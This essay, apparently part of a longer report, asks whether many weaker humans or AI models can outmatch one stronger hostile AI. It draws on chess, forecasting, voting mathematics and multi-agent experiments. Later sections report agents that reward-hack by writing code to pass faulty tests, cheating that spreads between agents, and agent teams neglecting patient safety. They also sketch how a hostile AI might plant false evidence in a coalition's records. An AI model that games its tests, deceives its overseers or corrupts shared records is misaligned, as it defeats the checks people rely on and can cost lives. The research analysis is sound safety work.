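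Nobody can give a permanent figure for how much material superior play can replace. Komodo struggled when it gave grandmasters a knight in games of moderate length, but within a few years another program was giving masters a rook in slow games. According to the post, that program could go further by studying each opponent's past games, since it now relies on a model of the average human. A coalition that measures an AI's abilities once and plans its defences around the result could make the same mistake as someone who relied on titotal's ten games.

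Even the largest handicaps are small next to a resource ratio of 99 to 1. The most the Lichess program offers is a queen and both rooks, which leaves its opponent with 39 points of material to its 20, or about 2 to 1. Every chess player also has a king, whose loss ends the game at once, but a coalition spread over many countries and companies has no equivalent.

Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so it excludes the secrets, betrayals and inventions that titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side. The chess programs also learned from hundreds of thousands of games in which losing had no consequences. An AI could prepare for a conflict by studying the enormous record of human behaviour, but it could not rehearse the conflict against the coalition's real defences without risking discovery.

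## Crowds and teams of people against single experts

The weaker player in a handicap game has extra pieces but still thinks alone, while a coalition would also have extra minds. Yudkowsky's Mr. Humman believed that four players of his own strength should be able to crush anyone. People have tested versions of that belief since the 1920s in laboratories, forecasting tournaments and games against world champions.

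### How a group's efforts combine

The psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by how members' efforts combine into a group result. In some tasks the efforts add up, as when people pull on a rope, and a big enough group beats any individual. In others the result depends on the average, best or worst member. The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes, lists how well a group should do in each case, which suggests when a group could beat a single expert.

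| Whose ability counts | Example | Expected group result | Can numbers beat one expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average member | Guessing the temperature of a room | Better than most members | Yes, if members make different mistakes and the expert is not too far ahead |
| The best member | Solving a puzzle | As good as the best member, if the group recognises who is right | Only if somebody in the group can match the expert |
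| The worst member | Keeping a secret | As bad as the worst member | No, and each extra member makes failure more likely |

A conflict with a lone AI would include all of these types of task. Estimating how much computing power it has stolen is an averaging task. Finding a flaw in its software takes only one good idea. Keeping it out of a shared network depends on the most careless member. If each of 99 companies has a 95% chance of keeping an intruder out, and one break-in exposes them all, the chance that they all keep it out is only 0.6%. The coalition can sometimes change the type of task. If the companies separate their networks, a break-in exposes only one company, and the other 98 can still contribute.

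Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much numbers add when the best member counts. Suppose a team of *n* equal players could always tell which of them was playing best, and their performances were independent. In the model behind the Elo formula, the team would then have an even chance against an expert rated

$$400 \times \log_{10} n$$

points above each member. That is about 240 points for Humman's team of four and about 800 for a team of 99. The estimate is optimistic about the team's judgement, but it ignores the possibility of combining one member's opening with another's endgame.

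### Averages, votes and shared mistakes

Suppose each person's estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors are independent. The average of *n* estimates then has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so the average of 99 estimates is about ten times as accurate as a single person's. An expert who is twenty times as accurate as one person is still more accurate than that average.

Independence matters a great deal here. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

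$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 99 people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones. At that correlation, even a very large crowd can't get its typical error below about a third of σ, the standard deviation of one person's error.

Majority votes behave in a similar way. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. If every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half and the votes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and its chance approaches 100% as it grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is

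$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. Sixty-seven such voters are enough to match one expert who is right 95% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is worse than a coin toss. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

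Votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot, because people who never speak to each other may have read the same reports and learned the same methods, and so tend to go wrong on the same questions. Suppose that four questions in five are straightforward and each voter gets them right 70% of the time, while the fifth is misleading and each voter gets it right 20% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 voters is right on almost every straightforward question and wrong on almost every misleading one. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the votes were independent. Adding voters would not raise its accuracy above 80%, so a single expert who is right 85% of the time would do better than a group of any size. If everyone copies one opinion leader who is as accurate as the other voters, the majority is right only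 60% of the time, however large the group is.

In this example the misleading questions arise by chance, but a clever opponent could create them. If the coalition's analysts all relied on the same records, a lone AI could deceive them all at once by planting convincing false evidence in those records.

Adding voters can also make a group less accurate when the new voters are less able than the existing ones. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. Adding two people who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 94%. The group could avoid the loss by giving the experts' votes more weight, but it would have to know who the experts were.

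### Whether diversity can beat ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups that solve problems by taking turns. They summed it up as "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a random group of varied problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individual performers.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which a problem has four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Each solver starts from one of them and either improves it or gets stuck.

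| Solver | From *a* | From *b* | From *c* | From *d* | Average value reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | stuck | *d* | stuck | 0.75 |
| 2 | stuck | *c* | stuck | stuck | 0.69 |
| 3 | *b* | stuck | stuck | stuck | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual. A team of copies of solver 1 still averages 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at *b*. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach *d*. Starting from *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves to *c*, and solver 1 moves to *d*.

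Hong and Page assume that there is a single best solver and an unlimited supply of copies of every solver. A team of top performers therefore consists of identical copies of the best solver, while a large enough random team almost certainly includes every type. They also assume that everyone agrees on the value of each solution, that nobody makes a solution worse, and that somebody can improve any solution except the best. Romaniega points out that under these assumptions the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, which is hard to believe of any real committee.

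The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. She noted that the theorem fails unless no two solutions have the same value, a condition the original paper did not state. Other scholars replied, mostly to defend the computer simulations that accompanied the theorem. Romaniega goes further than Thompson and argues that the theorem depends on somebody being more able exactly where the others fail. In the example, solver 3 differs from solver 1 but adds nothing, because it also gets stuck at *b*. Under assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic, including a ban on copies, ability beats diversity.

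The theorem is a poor guide to choosing a committee, but the clones it assumes do exist among AIs. Several different systems working together might solve a problem that stumps every copy of one system. That would help the coalition against a lone AI that relies on copies of itself. But even a varied coalition will get stuck if the problem has a step that only the lone AI can find.

### Groups against their best member

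In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw compared people working alone with groups of four on logic puzzles. On the first three puzzles, individuals produced 5 correct solutions out of a possible 63 (8%), and groups produced 8 out of 15 (53%). This does not prove that talking helped, because a group of four is more likely than one person to include a good solver. If each person had an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of four people working separately would solve it 28% of the time. The groups did better than that, but five groups is a small sample.

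Shaw thought that much of the benefit came from catching errors. According to AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. But no one solved the last two problems in the study. The groups kept rejecting bad ideas on those problems without getting any closer to a solution.

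Patrick Laughlin and colleagues set a harder test in 2006, comparing each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. Participants had to break a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed the value of one letter and learned whether they were right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

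Code-breaking suits groups because a member who works out a letter can prove it to the rest. Laughlin called this pattern "truth wins". He and Alan Ellis had earlier said that it requires members to share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and to have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the answer must also be able to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is correct.

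A much larger experiment, reported in *The Task Space*, shows how unusual Laughlin's result is. In it, 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen one of these individuals in 93% of conditions but beat the best one in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups did from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual.

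The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups did very well at unscrambling words, where anyone can see that a solution is right, and badly at moral dilemmas. They beat their best members at building words out of letters but not at writing advertisements, although both tasks call for creativity. Nobody can tell by looking at an advertisement whether people will click on it, so the groups spent their time arguing. In a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, which AI Impacts describes, groups likewise beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

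Even where groups won, they used their numbers inefficiently. In a task that involved sorting foods into categories, groups of three or six people produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. A coalition this inefficient would waste much of its advantage in resources. A coalition should do better on problems it can divide up in advance, and *The Task Space* found that groups had a larger advantage on such tasks.

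### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that groups differ in general ability, as individuals do. They gave groups of two to five people varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and a game of draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. The researchers called this general ability collective intelligence, and found that it depended more on how well members worked together than on the average or highest intelligence in the group.

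If that is right, a coalition could make up for weaker members by organising them better. Later studies differ on how much organisation matters. *Smart groups of smart people* (Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, 2017) found that the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Christoph Riedl and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, but found that how members collaborated mattered more than their individual skill. All these studies compare groups with other groups, so they cannot show whether a well-run group would beat someone much more able than any of its members.

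### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting offers a more direct comparison between crowds and experts, because forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency paid several teams to predict world events. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2% "superforecasters". In the first year, these were 58 of about 2,800 volunteers.

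Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). Ordinary forecasters who worked in teams were about 10% more accurate than the average forecast of a crowd working separately. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, beat those teams by about 20%. Teams of superforecasters then beat the markets by 15–30%. A small group of the best forecasters therefore outperformed much larger crowds, even when the crowds combined their opinions through a market.

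Size can still help the coalition, because a large population can supply experts as well as votes, as long as its members can keep score and are willing to defer to whoever does best. The organisers needed thousands of volunteers to find the 58 best forecasters, who did better in teams than alone. Keeping score is easy with forecasting questions because each has a definite answer within months. A coalition choosing whom to trust about an attack that has never happened would have no such scores to go by.

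### World champions against the public

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game against anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft's *Kasparov Makes First Move* (1999) describes the format, in which each side had 24 hours per move and the public chose its moves by vote. Four experts aged 14 to 19 published recommendations. They included the 16-year-old grandmaster Étienne Bacrot and Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion.

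About 50,000 people voted during the game against Kasparov, with more than 5,000 voting on a typical move. They held out for 62 moves before resigning, even though Kasparov could read the forum where they discussed their plans. He said afterwards that he often could not tell who was winning, and that he had put more energy into this game than any other in his career. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten the public in an earlier game in which the voters coordinated less.

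Voting alone does not explain the result, since 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes received 10%. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen attributes much of the public's success to Krush. Most of the other experts ignored the forum, but she searched it for good ideas, corresponded with strong players and published a tree of possible moves and replies, which saved people from repeating each other's analysis. On move 10, she suggested a new move that Kasparov called great. From then until move 50, the public played every move she recommended, including some that the other three advisers opposed. At move 51 the voters went against her for the first time in three months, and the game then swung decisively in Kasparov's favour.

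Nielsen sees the game as proof that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any single member's ability. Several readers of his essay disagreed. One, a strong player named Steven, argued that Krush, the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman and a few others did the real work while everyone else followed. He thought the voters' average ability was irrelevant because people who chose their own moves split their votes among many bad ones. He also thought the gap in skill was smaller than it looked. Kasparov was only 300–400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Khalifman, and a day per move let everyone consult books and try out moves on a board. At that pace, Steven found it surprisingly hard to beat people rated 1,000 points below him.

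The ratings support him. By the formula above, eight independent players of Krush's strength would have an even chance against someone 360 points stronger if they always recognised the best performance among them. A few dozen serious analysts could do as well, so the game can be explained without any special wisdom from the other 50,000. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush. Both men credit organised analysis, and they disagree mainly about how many people took part in it.

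In 2025 the public did better still, when more than 143,000 people on Chess.com drew in 32 moves against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. They played a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. According to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, five coaches guided the public, which cast 508,000 votes over six weeks, or about 16,000 a move.

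The game nearly ended on move five, when 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece. A sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Voters' mistakes usually cancel out because people make different ones, but here thousands of people overlooked the same reply. After that, the discussion became more organised. Dane Mattson, a coach, describes participants looking for popular moves that might lose the game and asking how Carlsen could win if they did not collapse. Carlsen said they never gave him a chance after the opening.

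A draw was a good result for the public, and playing safely is easier to organise than attacking. But the draw is imperfect evidence about human crowds, because nobody could stop the 143,000 people from privately consulting a chess program.

### Five professionals against AlphaGo

At a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, five Chinese Go professionals, all world champions, played as a team against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was stronger than any human player. The five could talk throughout the game and try out variations on their own board, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017). The team resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that they never had a chance.

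Under the optimistic formula, five equal players would gain about 280 rating points by working together. The five probably gained less, because they had studied the same tradition and so were likely to misjudge the same positions. Discussion can help a team choose the best move that any member suggests, but not if nobody suggests the right move or if the others cannot see that it is right.

This was a single game, and the professionals approached it light-heartedly, but it is still useful to compare it with the Kasparov game. Krush and her correspondents could follow Kasparov's ideas and sometimes improve on them. The five Go champions were far closer in skill to each other than to AlphaGo, so they had few different strengths to combine.

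### Amateurs with computers

A good procedure can sometimes make up for a large difference in skill. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help they liked, including computers and other people. The entrants included Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, and strong grandmasters with computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1,685 and about 1,400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his even stronger partner 2.5–1.5 in the final, and that some of their opponents in the event were rated 1,000 points above them.

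They used three ordinary computers and several chess programs. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they first picked about three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each of them then analysed different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They also knew which kinds of position each program evaluated badly, and they had prepared their openings thoroughly. In the decisive third game, they played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of computer games, and they reached move 16 with more time on the clock than they had started with.

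HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's general lesson that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a computer and a worse process. Though weak at chess, the amateurs were experts on chess programs, which supplied most of the chess skill. Their opponents also had partners and computers, so the amateurs did not win by outnumbering them.

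The advantage did not last. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports on a qualifying event two years later with 112 entrants. Five of the ten qualifiers were programs playing without human help, including the winner, which ran on 32 processors. None of the grandmasters qualified, and the 2005 winners' team finished 54th. Faster hardware and better programs had left people with fewer of the programs' mistakes to correct.

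In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov as describing the history of chess between humans and machines as a few decades of weak competition and a few years of real struggle, after which machines were better for good. If AI systems improve as quickly in other fields, people may be able to add much to a coalition's AIs for only a short time. After that, people would still own the factories and make the laws, but the coalition's chances in a contest of planning would depend on its AIs.

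### How wide a gap people have tested

Almost all of this evidence concerns gaps in ability within the human range. The laboratory studies compared ordinary adults with each other. The superforecasters were the top 2% of volunteers, and Kasparov was one or two classes above the people who analysed for the public. AlphaGo was beyond the human range, but probably not by much, since less than a year later another Go program, Fine Art, gave Ke Jie a handicap of only two stones.

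Across gaps in ability like these, people can usually check an answer they could not have found themselves. An amateur can follow a grandmaster's combination once someone plays it out, and a student can follow a proof that took a mathematician years. People might still manage this across a wider gap in fields with firm tests, such as mathematics, or software whose flaws anyone can reproduce. They would lose the ability sooner in politics and strategy, where even experts cannot agree afterwards on whether a decision was right.

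Chess could provide better measurements. Organisers could have teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 equally rated players play against programs of known strength, with teammates consulting one another but using no computer help, and calculate how many rating points each fourfold increase in team size adds. The formula for ideal teams gives 240 points for each increase. If the gain shrank as teams grew, there would be a limit to the rating gap that any number of similar players could close.

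## Many weaker AI models against one stronger model

Comparing teams of different sizes is much easier with AI models than with chess players, because a developer can copy a model as often as the hardware allows. Developers mainly combine the copies by collecting many answers and checking each one, taking the most common answer, or dividing a job among agents that exchange messages. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, as well as answer questions. Extra copies help a coalition a great deal in some of these arrangements and hardly at all in others.

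### Many tries and a reliable checker

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a task 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). With 230 tries, the chance rises to 90%, so 230 copies could match one copy of a model that succeeds 90% of the time. This works only if someone can tell which try succeeded, because an answer picked at random still has a 1% chance of being right.

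The checker has to be very good because the model produces so many wrong answers. Suppose the model is right about once in 100 tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in every 100 wrong ones. In 100 tries, it accepts about one right answer and one wrong one, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time, and more tries do not improve that. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits Stroebl and colleagues with the general result that a checker's errors limit how much repeated tries can help.

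*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a large gap between finding a right answer and choosing it on hard geometry problems. Doubling the number of tries from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. The share on which the system chose a right answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%, although it had a second model trained to judge the candidates. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that must find the right place to click on a screen. With a perfect checker, eight tries would have added 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points to the accuracy of the four models tested. Choosing the most central of the eight guesses changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

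Extra tries make it more likely that one of the answers is right, but they don't make the right answer easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for cases where whoever picks the answer has no other source of information. Running a program or checking a proof provides that information. A coalition could therefore use cheap copies to search its own software for flaws, since a working attack proves that a flaw exists, but it has no such test for guesses about what a hostile AI wants.

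The formula also assumes that the model has the same chance on every problem. A model that always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the others also averages 1%, but it still solves only 1% after 100 tries. Real models fall in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarises earlier work on maths, programming and formal proofs, which found that the share of problems solved at least once grows roughly as a power law. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives this pattern from how difficulty varies across problems. In their mathematical model, the share of solvable problems that remain unsolved after *n* tries shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −α. If α is 0.3, halving that share takes ten times as many tries.

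A finding in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) favours the weaker side. The paper studies cases in which further training raises a model's success rate on a single try but lowers the share of problems it can solve in 256 tries. With a reliable checker and enough computing power, the model would solve more problems without the further training, even though that training makes it look stronger.

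### Majority voting

Voting doesn't require a way to check answers, but a large vote can only return the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and asking the model once would be better.

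Voting can help a lot when mistakes vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early experiment in which taking the most common of 40 answers raised a Google model's score on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Using more than about 40 answers added little. Bay and Yearick also find that the vote settles within a few dozen answers, but they quote Brown and colleagues, who put the plateau at several hundred.

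Hard questions often have a tempting wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 answers on a difficult science test. For the small models tested, voting lowered the expected accuracy on most of the problems. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 problems they had set aside. They also tried two ways of telling from a few answers whether a vote would help, but neither prevented the loss of accuracy.

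### Why copies share their mistakes

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They give different answers only because the software picks each word partly at random. Voting cancels errors that come from this randomness, but not errors that come from the gaps in knowledge and bad habits that every copy shares.

*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested majority voting by asking Google's Gemini each question about a set of videos three times. The majority answer scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. When Gemini was wrong, it usually made the same mistake in at least two of the three runs, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

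Reasoning before answering does not stop models from making the same mistakes, and may make them do so more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models with their reasoning mode switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn independently were more likely to match when the model reasoned first, which makes agreement between copies weaker evidence that they are right. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

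A coalition could use models from different companies, but those models also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

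*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A coalition of the best available models may therefore have much less variety than you would expect from its size.

A coalition that chooses among its models' answers cannot get a question right if every model gets it wrong. If this happens on a share β of questions, the coalition can score at most 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this share for 67 leading models. It was close to zero on multiple-choice tests, where one of the 67 may pick the right option by luck, but not on open-ended maths and programming. It was also 2.5 to 8.3 times as large as the correlations between pairs of models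 implied, so estimates of a coalition's best possible score would be too high if they were based on testing models two at a time.

### Teams that divide the work

Agents that communicate can do more than vote, because each can work on a different part of a problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams of agents outperform a single agent when both get the same total amount of computation. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, and compared a single agent with four team designs. In one design, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. The other three used a coordinator, discussion between equals, or both. The table gives average success rates.

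| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in a game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The financial questions suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another searched the news. Crafting in the game, however, has to happen in a fixed order. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and finished. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing, and it used much of its budget on messages.

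Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt a team's performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule has exceptions, such as office tasks, where the best team design gained slightly. Their full statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results. They also estimate that mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator reviewed the work.

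Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why messages cost a team accuracy. Let *C* be everything a single agent has read and worked out, *M* the message it would send to a colleague, and *Y* the right answer. Since the agent writes *M* from *C*, a theorem of information theory guarantees that

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered documents, and a team that splits up the reading can then catch up.

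Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each the same number of thinking tokens (the word fragments that a model writes while reasoning). With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and the best team design 37.0%, but 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was again the best system or statistically tied with the best.

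A coalition with 99 times its opponent's computing power does not have to limit itself to the amount its opponent uses, and it could not usefully devote all that power to one agent's thinking. It still has to keep coordination from taking up too much of its teams' effort. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of each agent's effort.

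Equals are even harder to organise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a defined request and result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as independent peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would be in that position.

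### Dozens of agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Large teams can nevertheless complete very large projects. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how dozens of Anthropic's agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and produced about 6 billion tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need almost four years to produce that many tokens.

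Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on, and each statement had its own file, so agents did not overwrite each other's work.

Anthropic later gave the task to 1,000 agents running a newer model, with one agent leading the other 999. No researcher directed them, and they had only general tools, including a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first project, so the team's larger size accounts for only part of the improvement.

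The project had almost every feature that makes a large number of agents useful. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the agents had a route to follow. The work split into thousands of pieces, and Lean could reject any faulty piece immediately. A coalition rebuilding insecure software could organize its work similarly. Neither run tested whether a coalition can find a new idea that none of its models can think of alone.

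### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one experiment, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient.

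Teams chose to save money much more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second experiment, on recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from how capable its members are.

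On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across all five models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to notice that patients would die. When they did notice, they more often treated the problem as somebody else's. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news experiment.

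Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. In a coalition of rival companies, such a safety lead would need permission to inspect and change competitors' systems.

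### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the fault or submit the correct code anyway, but the rules forbade writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

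Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

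Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated. Over the next rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, a second warning removed almost all the remaining cheating. Every agent in the networks followed the rule on the next problem, but agents in another experiment kept cheating on a new task.

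These figures come mostly from one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A hostile AI that could slip one bad example into a coalition's shared records might corrupt many copies of a susceptible model. A coalition of different models would still have some members to report the problem, which is a better reason for variety than any gain from voting.

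### Copies on both sides

The lone AI can use all these methods too, because a strong model is as easy to copy as a weak one. At equal running costs, the coalition gets 99 tries for every one the lone AI gets.

Suppose the stronger model solves a problem 1% of the time and the lone AI can make 100 tries, which gives it a 63% chance of success. If the coalition's model solves the problem 0.01% of the time, its 9,900 tries also give it a 63% chance, so the stronger model's higher success rate offsets the coalition's 99 times as many tries. The coalition is almost certain to find the answer if its model succeeds 0.1% of the time, but extra copies don't help if its model never succeeds.

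This is the best case for the coalition, because it assumes a perfect checker. If both sides have to rely on voting, the lone AI has enough computing power for the few dozen votes that bring most of the benefit, and the coalition's thousands of further votes add almost nothing. If the stronger model were also larger, and each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the coalition would get 990 tries for each one the lone AI gets.

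## Whether the weaker side stays united

The coalition's members must pool their computing power to get 99 tries for every one the lone AI gets. They are rival companies and governments, and each would prefer that someone else bear the burden of the fight.

### Coalitions of three

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed that relative strength alone predicts who will ally with whom in a group of three. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists Caplow's four assumptions. The first three are that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible, and that allies' strengths add up. The fourth is that a strong member who tries to force a weak one into a bad alliance will drive it into a better one with the third party.

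| Strengths of A, B and C | Alliance Caplow predicts |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two |
| 3, 2, 2 | B and C |
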